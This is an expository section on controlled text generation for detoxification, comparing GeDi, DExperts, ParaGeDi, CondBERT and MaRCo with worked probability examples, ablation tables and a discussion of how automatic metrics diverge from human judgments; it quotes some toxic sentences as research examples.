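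Training data seems to matter less, at least for sentiment. Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi's guide on the same reviews as their own models, and GeDi then controlled sentiment slightly less well. They conclude that combining the models' probabilities directly works better than first turning them into class probabilities. But the two systems also differed in strength and filtering, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the formula. A fairer test would run both rules on the same pair of guides and the same candidate list, with strengths set so that both produce equally toxic text.

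### The same pressure at every position

GeDi steers each new token less as the text grows, whereas DExperts uses only the current token's ratio and raises it to the same exponent at every position. When the text looks neutral and a word shifts GeDi's estimate only slightly, GeDi's exponent on that ratio at token $t$ is about $15/t$ for $\omega = 30$. This exceeds DExperts' exponent of 2 through the seventh token and falls to 0.75 by the twentieth.

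This makes DExperts more reliable late in a long text. At the hundredth token of the earlier example, GeDi still gave "idiot" a probability of 0.40. If the two guides made the same predictions there, DExperts would give it a probability of less than 0.01.

The drawback is that DExperts keeps favouring words typical of civil comments even after a long civil passage, where GeDi would steer less because its estimate is already high. The guides' predictions do change with the prefix, so the ratios may move closer to 1 in calm text, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

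### Penalties without rewards

If the rewards for safe words cause unnecessary drift, one remedy is to keep only the penalties. In the three-word example, this means replacing every ratio above 1 with 1. At strength 2, the probability of "idiot" then falls to 0.01, while "mistake" gets 0.59 and "plan" 0.40. The two harmless words stay in a proportion of 3 to 2 at any strength.

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) tested a rule of this kind in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*. Their toxic model was the base model with a prompt that made it toxic, so they needed no fine-tuning. One version subtracted the toxic model's predictions for every token, like toxic-only DExperts. The other penalised only tokens to which the toxic model gave a higher probability than the base model did. They had three models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from a forum on the website 4chan.

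| Toxicity / perplexity | Llama 2 13B | Pythia 12B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.288 / 13.5 | 0.264 / 22.9 | 0.269 / 19.8 |
| Subtracting everywhere | 0.208 / 12.7 | 0.183 / 32.4 | 0.190 / 23.1 |
| Penalties only | 0.201 / 11.1 | 0.170 / 22.9 | 0.193 / 19.7 |

Toxicity was about the same with either rule, but the penalties-only rule gave lower perplexity on all three models, and never higher than that of unsteered text. It did so at a much higher strength, which by the paper's formulas corresponds to an exponent of 24 on the ratio between the base model and the toxic one, compared with 1.5 for subtracting everywhere. These results support the idea that rewards for safe words cause much of the loss of fluency, though Dekoninck and colleagues did not test this idea on separately trained civil and toxic models.

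Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *Detoxification for LLM* to rewrite toxic training data. They argue that ordinary contrastive decoding suppresses too many informative tokens and can make the text incoherent. Their method lowers only the logits of tokens that a small toxic model prefers more strongly than the base model does. The number of tokens it penalizes and the size of the penalty both grow with the disagreement between the two models, so passages where the models agree stay nearly unchanged.

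## How can steering rewrite a toxic sentence and keep its meaning?

In 2021, Dale and colleagues adapted GeDi to rewrite sentences and called the result ParaGeDi, short for "paraphrasing GeDi". They kept the style-conditioned guide but replaced the base model with a paraphraser, which restates a sentence in other words.

### A paraphraser, a guide and a classifier

ParaGeDi combines three models. The paraphraser is a version of T5, a model that reads a whole input text before it writes an output. It learned from a random 2% of ParaNMT, a collection of 50 million English sentences paired with paraphrases that were made by translating from Czech. The guide is GPT-2 medium, fine-tuned on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments with one control code for toxic text and another for polite text. The third model, a toxicity classifier, is a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. A rewrite takes four steps:

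1. T5 reads the toxic sentence and the rewrite so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The guide reads only the rewrite so far, once behind each code. Its two sets of probabilities change T5's.
3. A procedure called beam search keeps the ten most probable unfinished rewrites, extends each of them and again keeps the best ten, until it has ten complete sentences.
4. The classifier scores the ten sentences, and the program returns the least toxic one.

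Dale and colleagues illustrate the second step with the sentence "cmon man, the article was complete trash!" The rewrite so far is "Man, the article was a whole". The first three columns below are theirs, except for the paraphraser's probability for "new". They round it to 0.00, and the table uses an assumed value of 0.002. The last column is calculated as if these seven words were the only candidates.

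| Next word | Paraphraser | Toxic code | Polite code | Guide's probability of non-toxic | Steered, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| crap | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| mess | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| damn | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| hell | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| bunch | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
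| new | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

The paraphraser alone gives "trash" and "crap" the highest probabilities. With the guide, "mess" becomes the most likely word, and the sentence is still a complaint about the article. The results in the original illustration match a slightly simpler rule than the method's formula. That rule, which is DExperts' rule at strength 1, multiplies the paraphraser's probability by the polite value and divides by the toxic one. It makes "mess" six times as likely as "trash", while the method's formula makes it 2.4 times as likely.

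Dale and colleagues' released code for ParaGeDi, *Detoxification*, also differs from GeDi in how it uses the text so far. GeDi averages the evidence from all tokens, so its effect on each new token fades as the text grows. ParaGeDi's code compares the probabilities of only the newest token under the two control codes, so the guide steers every token by the same rule. A note in the code lists adding the earlier evidence as future work.

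### Why GPT-2 needed a new vocabulary

Like GeDi, ParaGeDi needs a guide model with the same vocabulary as the base model. GeDi used versions of GPT-2 for both, but ParaGeDi's base model is T5, which splits text differently. A word that is one token for T5 may be two for GPT-2, so GPT-2 would have no single probability to combine with T5's.

Dale and colleagues therefore gave GPT-2 medium the vocabulary of T5 and adapted its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, before they fine-tuned it. It made sense to change the guide, which needed further training anyway, and leave the paraphraser as it was. Any other paraphraser with T5's vocabulary can then replace the original.

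### The guide never reads the source

Let $x$ be the toxic source sentence, $y$ the rewrite and $c$ the civil style. The steering rule still holds if the source is added to every condition:

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c) \;\propto\; P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\;P(c \mid y_{\le t}, x)$$

The paraphraser supplies the first factor. The second is the probability that the rewrite will turn out civil, given both the rewrite so far and the source. Estimating it would take a guide that had learned from toxic sentences paired with rewrites of known style, and such data were scarce. ParaGeDi drops the source from this factor:

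$$P(c \mid y_{\le t}, x) \;\approx\; P(c \mid y_{\le t})$$

Dale and colleagues concede that this step is not "fully justified", but it lets them train the two models separately. The paraphraser can learn from unlabelled pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and the guide can learn from single sentences labelled by style. Both kinds of data exist in large amounts.

The approximation is quite good for a finished rewrite, because whether a sentence is toxic depends mostly on its own words. It is worse for an unfinished one. If the rewrite so far is "Man, the article was", a guide that also used the words "complete trash" from the original sentence could predict a rude ending. ParaGeDi's guide relies only on how ordinary comments with this beginning continue, so it will tend to underestimate the risk.

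The larger problem is that the second factor doesn't measure whether the rewrite makes the same claim as the source, so the paraphraser alone has to keep the meaning. A perfect guide would do no harm here, but a real one also rewards words that are merely more common in civil comments, probably including words of praise.

In an invented example, the paraphraser has reached "The article was" and gives "bad" a probability of 0.60 and "good" 0.05, while the guide's values for the two words are 0.5 and 0.8. At strength 1, "bad" is still 7.5 times as likely as "good". At strength 6, "good" is more likely, and the rewrite praises an article that the writer attacked. The guide's score rises both when "mess" replaces "trash" and when "good" replaces "bad", so the score doesn't distinguish a change of tone from a change of meaning. One of ParaGeDi's published rewrites shows such a shift in meaning,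 turning "your statements show me how ignorant you are" into a sentence that calls the person indifferent.

Other errors probably occur because the paraphraser builds words from pieces. Dale and colleagues note that ParaGeDi sometimes replaces a toxic word with a harmless one that looks similar. For example, "bitch i warned yall" became "Bits I've warned a lot." The paraphraser may have started to copy the first word before the guide made the piece needed to complete it unlikely.

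Because the parts are separate, Dale and colleagues could also try a better paraphraser. They searched ParaNMT for sentence pairs that were similar in meaning and length but differed by at least 50 percentage points in toxicity score, and found 500,000. In a sample they checked by hand, about half the pairs were real detoxifications. In 40%, both sentences were toxic or both were safe, and 10% were not valid paraphrases. A T5 fine-tuned on these pairs already tends to use civil wording, so the guide has less to correct. The MTS-Skoltech laboratory, where they did this work, has published the pairs and this paraphraser.

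### Strength and smoothing

As in GeDi, an exponent $w$ on the guide's value sets how much influence the guide has. A high $w$ removes more toxicity but also amplifies the guide's unintended biases. ParaGeDi adds two features that limit this side effect.

The first is smoothing, which deals with tokens that are rare under both codes. Suppose a token has a probability of one in ten million under the polite code and one in a billion under the toxic code. The guide's probability of non-toxic text is then 0.99, although neither figure means much. At $w = 10$, this token would gain a factor of about 900 over a neutral one. ParaGeDi adds a small constant $\alpha$ to the probabilities under both codes before comparing them:

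$$P_\alpha(c \mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{\alpha + P(c)\,P(y_{\le t}\mid c)}{\sum_{c'}\big(\alpha + P(c')\,P(y_{\le t}\mid c')\big)}$$

The released code adds the constant $\alpha$ to each token's own probability. With $\alpha = 0.00001$, the value for the rare token drops from 0.99 to 0.50, so the guide no longer favours it. The value for "trash" stays at 0.17, because $\alpha$ is tiny compared with that word's probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05. DExperts' shortened candidate list guards against the same problem. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to DExperts' guidance strength and to the scale in GeDi's formulas.

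### Why a low ceiling favours deletion

The second addition is a pair of bounds, $l$ and $u$, on the guide's value:

$$P_{\alpha,l,u}(c \mid y_{\le t}) = \max\big(l,\ \min(u,\ P_\alpha(c \mid y_{\le t}))\big)$$

The upper bound $u$ limits how much the guide can reward a word. The article example shows the effect at a strength of 10, again with only seven candidates. The table omits "crap", "damn" and "hell", which fall to zero along with "trash".

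| Next word | Paraphraser, rescaled | $w = 10$, no bounds | $w = 10$, $u = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| mess | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| bunch | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| new | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The paraphraser makes "mess" 15 times as likely as "new". This preference helps keep the meaning, since "a whole new" would lead the sentence away from the complaint. Without bounds, the guide's values of 0.67 for "mess" and 0.83 for "new" raise the probability of "new" to almost a third. Setting $u = 0.5$ caps both values at 0.5, which restores the 15 to 1 odds. "Trash" keeps its value of 0.17, and its probability falls to almost zero in either case.

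A low $u$ thus removes most of the guide's rewards but keeps its penalties. Rewards bring in polite words that the paraphraser would hardly have used, whereas penalties only remove words that it would have used. The model therefore replaces the rude word with the paraphraser's next most likely word. The penalties-only rule that Dekoninck and colleagues tested two years later works on the same principle. ParaGeDi needed the ceiling, because without it the model began to invent content.

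The lower bound $l$ limits the penalties. With $l = 0.3$, "trash" would count as 0.3 instead of 0.17, and a paraphraser that gave the word a very high probability could still use it. The released code applies the bounds to the logarithm of the guide's value, measured relative to the average over the vocabulary. An upper bound of zero therefore means that no token gains more than an average one.

### The two meanings of lambda

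ParaGeDi's guide learns from the same generative loss $\mathcal{L}_G$ and discriminative loss $\mathcal{L}_D$ as GeDi's, but the two papers attach the weight $\lambda$ to opposite losses:

$$\text{GeDi: } \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_G + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_D \qquad\qquad \text{ParaGeDi: } \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_G$$

Krause and colleagues trained their main sentiment guide with $\lambda = 0.6$, which corresponds to 0.4 in ParaGeDi's notation. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives an ordinary style-conditioned language model in GeDi, but in ParaGeDi it gives a guide trained only to classify. This was the only setting that clearly harmed ParaGeDi's rewrites.

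### Choosing among ten finished rewrites

The guide scores one token at a time, so it can miss an insult made of ordinary words. The classifier in the last step can catch such an insult because it scores the complete sentence. But beam search tends to return ten nearly identical sentences, so the classifier often has little to choose from.

A rewrite passes through two models that favor civil text, and neither compares it with the source sentence. If nine candidates keep the complaint and the tenth leaves it out, the classifier will often give the tenth the lowest toxicity score. Dale and colleagues made the classifier step optional and found that it made the output less toxic but slightly less similar to the source.

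They measured the results with a different classifier from the one that picked the best of ten candidates, because picking the best of ten also picks out the classifier's mistakes. Both were RoBERTa models, trained on separate parts of about 2 million comments released by Jigsaw. Suppose all ten candidates are toxic, and the first classifier wrongly passes each one with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. It then has a 65% chance of passing at least one. If it also graded the output, it would count 65% of these failures as successes. A second classifier with the same error rate but unrelated errors would count only 10%. In practice the errors are related, since both classifiers have the same design and learned from the same kind of labels.

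### CondBERT replaces single words

ParaGeDi generates the whole sentence again, including the words that were harmless. The alternative is to edit the sentence in place, most simply by deleting every word that appears on a list of rude words. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021) used this method as a baseline in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*. They point out that no list is complete, and that deletion fails when the sentence needs the rude word's meaning.

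CondBERT, the second method of Dale and colleagues, puts something in the word's place. It first has to find the toxic words. A simple classifier learns to separate toxic from neutral sentences by adding up one weight per word, regardless of order. After training, the words with the highest weights are mostly insults and swear words, and the weight, after normalisation, serves as the word's toxicity score $s$. In a sentence of $n$ words, CondBERT replaces those that score above

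$$t = \max\Big(0.2,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max(s_1, \dots, s_n)\Big)$$

If the rudest word scores 0.9, the threshold is 0.45, and mildly suspicious words stay. If the rudest word scores 0.3, the threshold is 0.2, so that word is still removed. The earlier Russian version used one fixed threshold for all sentences.

BERT then proposes replacements. It was trained to fill gaps in sentences, so it can use the words on both sides. Without a penalty on toxic words, it often fills the gap with another rude word because the rest of the sentence suggests one. CondBERT therefore lowers the logits of toxic tokens. The notebook of *Detoxification* that reproduces the published results subtracts ten times the logarithm of a token's odds of being toxic from its logit. For a token with a toxicity of 0.9, this divides its probability relative to a neutral token by about 3.5 billion. Tokens with a toxicity below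 0.5 receive no penalty.

Two more steps help preserve the meaning. BERT can use the original word when it generates substitutes, and the program ranks those substitutes by how similar their embeddings are to the original word's. The meaning can still change, because words with opposite meanings appear in similar sentences and often have similar embeddings. In the paper's example, the candidates to replace "hate" in "they are all commies who hate the USA" are "love", "live in" and "disagree with".

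CondBERT can replace one word with several, as two of those candidates show. It builds these phrases token by token with a beam search and scores them by the harmonic mean of the tokens' probabilities, which is low if any token is improbable. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.46 but a harmonic mean of 0.02. In a demonstration included with the code, CondBERT rewrites "You are an idiot!" as "you are an old man !"

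### One sentence through both systems

One of the mildest sentences that Dale and colleagues publish is "can someone please fix that crap ?" Its only rude word is "crap", and a person would probably rewrite it as "Can someone please fix that?"

This is an easy case for CondBERT because only "crap" has a toxicity score above the threshold. BERT proposes nouns that fit after "fix that", the penalty rules out the rude ones, and the ranking favours a word of similar meaning. The output is "can someone please fix that stuff ?" The rest of the sentence is unchanged, including the missing capital letter and the space before the question mark.

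ParaGeDi returned "Can someone please do that?" The capitalization and spacing are now correct and the rude word is gone, but the sentence has also lost "fix", so it no longer says that something is broken. The paper doesn't print the intermediate probabilities, so it is unclear which step caused the loss. The guide may have scored "do" as slightly more typical of polite comments than "fix", or a candidate with "fix" may have been among the final ten and had a slightly higher toxicity score. Either step could make this mistake because neither compares its output with the source sentence.

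ParaGeDi does better, however, on "cut the damn funding and lets move on to the next program". It left out "damn" and wrote "Cut the funding and move on to the next program." CondBERT has to replace the word, and its version begins "cut the amount of the funding", which means spending less, when the writer may have wanted to spend nothing. A swear word used only for emphasis has no polite synonym, so it is best deleted, which is easy for a model that rewrites the whole sentence.

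Fixed word scores also ignore context. In British slang, "smoke a fag" means to smoke a cigarette. CondBERT treated "fag" as a slur and changed the phrase to "smoke a great deal", while ParaGeDi changed it to "smoke a cigar".

### MaRCo looks for disagreement

Some offensive sentences contain no offensive word. *Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", a racist allusion to slavery. CondBERT returned it unchanged because none of its words is rude. MaRCo, short for "mask and replace with context", applies the idea behind DExperts to editing. It uses a civil model and a toxic model to find suspicious words and replace them.

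All its models are versions of BART, which learned to restore damaged sentences. Hallinan and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on a million non-toxic comments and another on 100,000 toxic ones. To find suspicious words, the program hides each word in turn and asks both copies what belongs in the gap. If $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the civil and the toxic model's probabilities for the gap at position $i$, their disagreement is

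$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P^+ \,\|\, P^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P^- \,\|\, P^+)$$

where KL is the divergence that PPLM also uses to compare two sets of probabilities. The paper calls $d_i$ the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but that measure compares each distribution with the average of the two and has an upper limit. The printed formula has none.

MaRCo masks every word whose disagreement is more than 1.2 times the average for the sentence. Because the threshold is relative, one blatant slur can keep a milder insult from being masked. Suppose a sentence of ten words has one disagreement of 5, one of 1 and eight of 0.5. The average is 1 and the threshold 1.2, so MaRCo masks only the word that scores 5. Without that word, the threshold would be 0.67, and MaRCo would mask the word that scores 1. The relative threshold also means that MaRCo will usually mask something even in a harmless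 sentence.

The replacement step has a safeguard against this. The base model reads the original sentence, while the civil and toxic models read the masked one. At each step, the program combines their logits:

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, x^{m}) = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha_1 z^+ - \alpha_2 z^-\big)$$

Here $x^m$ is the masked sentence, and the strengths of the civil and toxic models are set separately. The base model's task is to reproduce its input, so it raises the probability of the original word in every position. A masked word is restored if the civil and toxic models give it similar probabilities, and replaced if the toxic model finds it much more likely than the civil model does.

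MaRCo rewrote the sentence about cotton to end in "pick all that up". BART can also fill a gap with nothing, which CondBERT cannot do. MaRCo removed the word "black" from the complaint "There's so many black people around". Its version no longer mentions race, but it changes the meaning, because the hostility to black people was the content of the sentence. A civil rewrite of such a sentence has to change its claim, and a method's designers have to decide how much of the meaning to keep.

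ParaGeDi rewrote the same complaint as "I've been living here for a long time." However, Hallinan and colleagues did not run the full system. They left out beam search and the final classifier, so ParaGeDi had one attempt per sentence.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *XDetox*, combine MaRCo with a classifier. They argue that disagreement between two models also marks harmless words, so they use ParaGeDi's toxicity classifier to compute how much each word contributes to a toxic classification, then mask the words that contribute most. MaRCo's models fill the gaps several times, and the program keeps the version whose words contribute least to a toxic classification. This last step, which like ParaGeDi's ranks the candidates by toxicity alone, reduced toxicity on all four of their datasets. In the example that introduces the method, "An ugly life for an ugly man" becomes "An amazing life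 for an ordinary man."

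## What does stronger steering cost in meaning and fluency?

A paraphrase that preserves the meaning of an insult is usually still insulting. Dale and colleagues tested their systems on the 10,000 sentences that their classifier scored as most toxic, and the T5 paraphraser alone produced a non-toxic rewrite 15% of the time. Adding ParaGeDi's guide and final classifier raised that share to 95%, but lowered similarity to the source from 0.90 to 0.66 and fluency from 0.87 to 0.80.

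Some of the loss in similarity is unavoidable because SIM compares the rewrite with the whole toxic sentence, including the insult. Even a perfect detoxification will normally score below an unchanged copy. The rest depends on how the steering works.

### ParaGeDi with one part removed

To see what each part of ParaGeDi contributes, Dale and colleagues switched the parts off one at a time.

| Version | ACC | SIM | FL | J |
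|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ParaGeDi | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Guidance strength of 1 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| No upper bound on the guide's value | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| No reranking | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| No beam search | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| No smoothing | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Guide trained without the discriminative loss | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
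| Guide trained without the generative loss | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The full system's fluency varies between 0.77 and 0.80 across the paper's experiments, so a gap of one or two hundredths means little.

At a strength of 1, the setting that follows from Bayes' rule, 44% of the rewrites were still toxic. This may be because the guide was too weak to outweigh the paraphraser's preference for words from the source. For example, suppose the paraphraser gives a rude word from the source a probability of 0.90 and a civil alternative 0.05, and the guide's values are 0.17 and 0.67, as they were for "trash" and "mess". At strength 1, the rude word is still more than 4.5 times as likely as the civil one. At strength 5, the civil word is more than 50 times as likely. But the higher exponent also magnifies small differences in the guide's values for harmless words, which probably explains much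 of the drop in similarity from 0.80 to 0.66. Fluency hardly changed.

Without the ceiling on the guide's rewards, 99% of ParaGeDi's rewrites were non-toxic, but the model invented content and similarity to the source fell by almost half, to 0.35. DRG-RetrieveOnly, a baseline that returns a similar non-toxic sentence from the training data, scored 0.33. ParaGeDi's rewrites were therefore about as close to the source as sentences written independently of it. They were still fairly fluent, so someone who saw only the output might not notice a problem.

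Reranking, in which a classifier picks the least toxic of ten finished rewrites, cut the share of toxic output from 13% to 5%. Similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.66, as expected, since the classifier ignores the source. Reranking five candidates gave results between those for no reranking and those for ten candidates.

Without beam search, the program commits to each word before comparing possible continuations, and fluency fell to 0.70. The share of non-toxic rewrites also fell, to 0.88, because the classifier had only one candidate to select from. Removing smoothing lowered similarity only slightly.

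Although the guide writes no text itself, training it only to classify made the rewrites less fluent. Such a guide was also worse at removing toxicity (0.77) than one trained only as a language model (0.90), probably because a guide that has only learned to classify complete comments scores single words unreliably, which adds noise to the paraphraser's choices.

### Equal totals, different compromises

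In the ablation table, J is always within 0.02 of the product of the average ACC, SIM and FL, so a relative change in any of them changes J by about the same proportion. Going from strength 1 to the full system multiplies ACC by 1.7 and SIM by 0.83, and J rises by about a third. Beyond that, more steering can raise ACC by at most another 5% but could lower SIM much further. J is therefore highest at a setting where nearly all the output is non-toxic but much of the meaning may be lost.

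One very low score is enough to make J low. The unguided paraphraser has excellent similarity and fluency but a J of 0.11. A system called SST made 80% of its output non-toxic with a similarity of 0.55, but its fluency of 0.12 brought its J down to 0.05.

Totals in the middle of the range are harder to interpret because different trade-offs can produce similar totals. ParaGeDi scores 0.38 at strength 1 and 0.37 with the classification-only guide. At strength 1, its sentences are well written but nearly half remain toxic, while the classification-only guide removes more toxicity but makes the writing worse. The full system and the version without reranking both score 0.50, but the full system leaves about 50 of every thousand rewrites toxic, compared with about 130 without reranking. A company that runs a chatbot would probably care about that difference. For a tool that suggests wordings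 to a human writer, the version without reranking might be the better choice.

CondBERT, which replaces single words, also reached a J of 0.50, with an ACC of 0.94, a SIM of 0.69 and an FL of 0.77. It leaves more than 80% of the tokens unchanged, which helps similarity, but a replacement word doesn't always fit the sentence. When Dale and colleagues removed its penalty on toxic words, ACC, SIM and FL became 0.57, 0.79 and 0.82, almost the same as ParaGeDi's at strength 1, but J was lower, at 0.33 against 0.38. Since J combines the scores within each sentence, CondBERT's most faithful and fluent outputs were probably toxic more often than ParaGeDi's.

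Machine translation is a useful comparison because it damages sentences but isn't designed to remove toxicity. Translating the test sentences into Igbo and back made 37% of them non-toxic, with a similarity score (SIM) of 0.68 and a fluency score of 0.57. ParaGeDi had about the same SIM but made 95% of the sentences non-toxic. Translating them into French and back was much more accurate but kept nearly all the toxicity.

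### A better base model

The trade-off also depends on the model being steered. Dale and colleagues fine-tuned the paraphraser on the toxic and safe sentence pairs they had mined from ParaNMT, then used it in place of the regular one.

| Paraphraser | Guided by ParaGeDi? | ACC | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | No | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Mined pairs | No | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
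| Regular | Yes | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Mined pairs | Yes | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

With the new paraphraser, which already tends towards civil wording, ParaGeDi removed more toxicity and produced more fluent text. But similarity stayed at 0.66, so by this measure the better paraphraser didn't recover any of the meaning lost through steering.

Yang and Klein found a similar advantage for steering a model that has access to the source text. They used FUDGE to translate informal Spanish phone conversations into more formal English, steering an ordinary translation model with a classifier that predicted formality. They compared this with translating first and then rewriting the English with a separate T5 model trained on the same formality data.

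They scored meaning with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences an output shares with human translations. People had edited these translations to make them fluent. A second classifier measured formality.

| Method | BLEU | Formality | BLEU, base model fine-tuned | Formality, base model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 16.98 | 0.45 | 22.03 | 0.41 |
| Translation, then rewriting | 7.87 | 0.96 | 9.63 | 0.97 |
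| Translation with FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 | 22.18 | 0.48 |

The separate rewriting step made nearly everything formal but cut the BLEU score by more than half. Yang and Klein attribute the drop to overfitting, since the T5 model was trained on texts about entertainment and music and applied their style to conversations about other topics. FUDGE raised BLEU slightly, perhaps because making the output a little more formal brought it closer to the cleaned-up references. In one example, it changed "Ah, in my, in England, for example" to "Ah, in England, for example."

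But FUDGE raised formality by only 0.06 or 0.07. Yang and Klein kept the guidance strength at 1, so their experiment doesn't show how much meaning FUDGE would lose at a formality of 0.96. The experiment supports mild guidance, but ParaGeDi's results at strength 1 show that mild guidance may not be enough for insults.

Later systems use stronger base models but still show the trade-off. In the Russian tests of *MultiParaDetox* (2024), a LLaMA model given only a prompt scored 0.896 for style and 0.285 for similarity, much like ParaGeDi without its ceiling. A smaller translation model, mBART, did far better after training on human-written pairs of toxic and civil sentences, scoring 0.772 for style and 0.750 for similarity. *GPT-DETOX* (2024) reports the opposite problem with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the prompt included example rewrites, the model preserved more of the content but also more of the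 toxicity, so more sentences got a J of zero.

### What human raters found

Dale and colleagues also had people judge the rewrites of 200 sentences. Three of the five annotators, all researchers in language processing, scored each rewrite 0, 0.5 or 1 for style, meaning and fluency. The source sentences were somewhat easier than average because the team had left out those that made no sense. Mask & Infill, an older system that also replaces single words, had the best automatic score among the existing methods.

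| System | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Joint score | Perfect rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaGeDi | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 20% |
| CondBERT | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 14% |
| Mask & Infill | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.27 | about 1.5% |

The only statistically significant difference between ParaGeDi and CondBERT was in fluency. The averages are close to the automatic ones and confirm that both systems are weakest at preserving meaning.

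The last column is the share of rewrites that got the top score from all three annotators on all three questions. It is much lower than the joint score because a rewrite that keeps half the meaning gets half a point in the joint score and nothing here. It also counts disagreement between annotators as failure, and they disagreed a lot about meaning, with an agreement of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the true share of usable rewrites is probably higher than 20%, but well below what a joint score of 0.55 might suggest.

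About half of ParaGeDi's rewrites conveyed the meaning more or less adequately. In others, the system left out the part that was difficult to rewrite. It turned "why we gotta have this miscegenation crap ?" into "Why do we need to have it?", which removes the subject of the complaint along with the rude word. Sometimes it reversed a fact, as when a writer who claimed to be "a rookie pilot" became someone who had "been a pilot for a while". Sometimes it produced nonsense, such as "I was an ad" for "i was such an asshole".

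CondBERT kept the sentence structure but often inserted a word with the wrong meaning, frequently the opposite one. It replaced "racists" with "politicians", "selfish" with "misunderstood" and "to troll and harass" with "to try out and help". Fewer than 40% of its rewrites preserved the meaning. These errors are harder to spot than ParaGeDi's nonsense because the rest of the sentence is unchanged.

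Dale and colleagues conclude that neither system was ready for automatic use where meaning matters. They recommend the systems for suggesting edits to writers, or for chatbots where a clumsy answer does less harm than a toxic one.

Newer systems get better human ratings. In *DetoxLLM* (2024), raters judged 67.5% of the main model's rewrites to be both non-toxic and faithful to the source, compared with 40.6% for the earlier ParaDetox model. The rating scale was different, so these figures aren't comparable to ParaGeDi's 20%.

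### When human rewrites score below machine rewrites

If the automatic scores were reliable, good human rewrites would score highest. Dale and colleagues could check this on Yelp reviews, where people had rewritten positive sentences as negative ones and vice versa.

| Rewrites of Yelp sentences | ACC | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.445 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.515 |
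| Mask & Infill | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.420 |
| CondBERT | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.338 |

ParaGeDi scored clearly higher than the human rewrites. Multiplying SIM by FL gives 0.55 for both, so ParaGeDi's whole lead comes from the sentiment classifier, which rejected 19% of the human rewrites although presumably almost all of them were correct. A system can exceed the human accuracy of 0.81 without being better, by writing sentences that are more typical of their class than a person would write, so Dale and colleagues treat any higher accuracy on this test as unreliable. On BLEU, ParaGeDi ranked second to last among the seven systems because it rewords so much that it shares few word sequences with the human versions.

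They also compared how each automatic measure and their annotators ranked the detoxified sentences, using Spearman correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.51 for ACC, 0.54 for FL and only 0.34 for SIM. Using the classifier's confidence instead of a yes-or-no label raised the correlation for style to 0.59, and replacing FL with perplexity lowered the correlation for fluency to 0.45.

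The weakness of SIM is a serious problem because these systems lose meaning more often than any other quality. Embeddings separate opposites poorly, so replacing "hate" with "love" may lower the SIM score only slightly, while removing a long string of swear words may lower it a lot even if the message survives.

A Russian detoxification contest produced a more extreme case. In *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) scored the entries automatically and had ten to twelve native speakers judge each output. One team had added artificial sentences to its training data, choosing those with the highest automatic scores.

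| Entry | Automatic J | Human J |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on high-scoring artificial sentences | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Large T5, best of 20 candidates by J | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Baseline T5 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Human rewrites | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Deleting words on a list | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Unchanged input | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Human readers found the entry with the best automatic score almost worthless. The human rewrites ranked eleventh of fifteen by the automatic score and first by the human score. The second row may be more relevant in practice, since that team used an ordinary method. It took a larger version of the baseline, generated 20 candidates for each sentence and kept the one with the highest J. The automatic score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, but the human score did not improve.

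For individual sentences, the correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.42 for style, 0.25 for similarity, 0.02 for fluency and 0.14 for J. Systems with high automatic similarity tended to get low human scores for style, because the easiest way to keep a sentence similar to a toxic original is to leave it toxic. The automatic measures worked best on systems that only delete or replace words, and worst on the better systems that rephrase.

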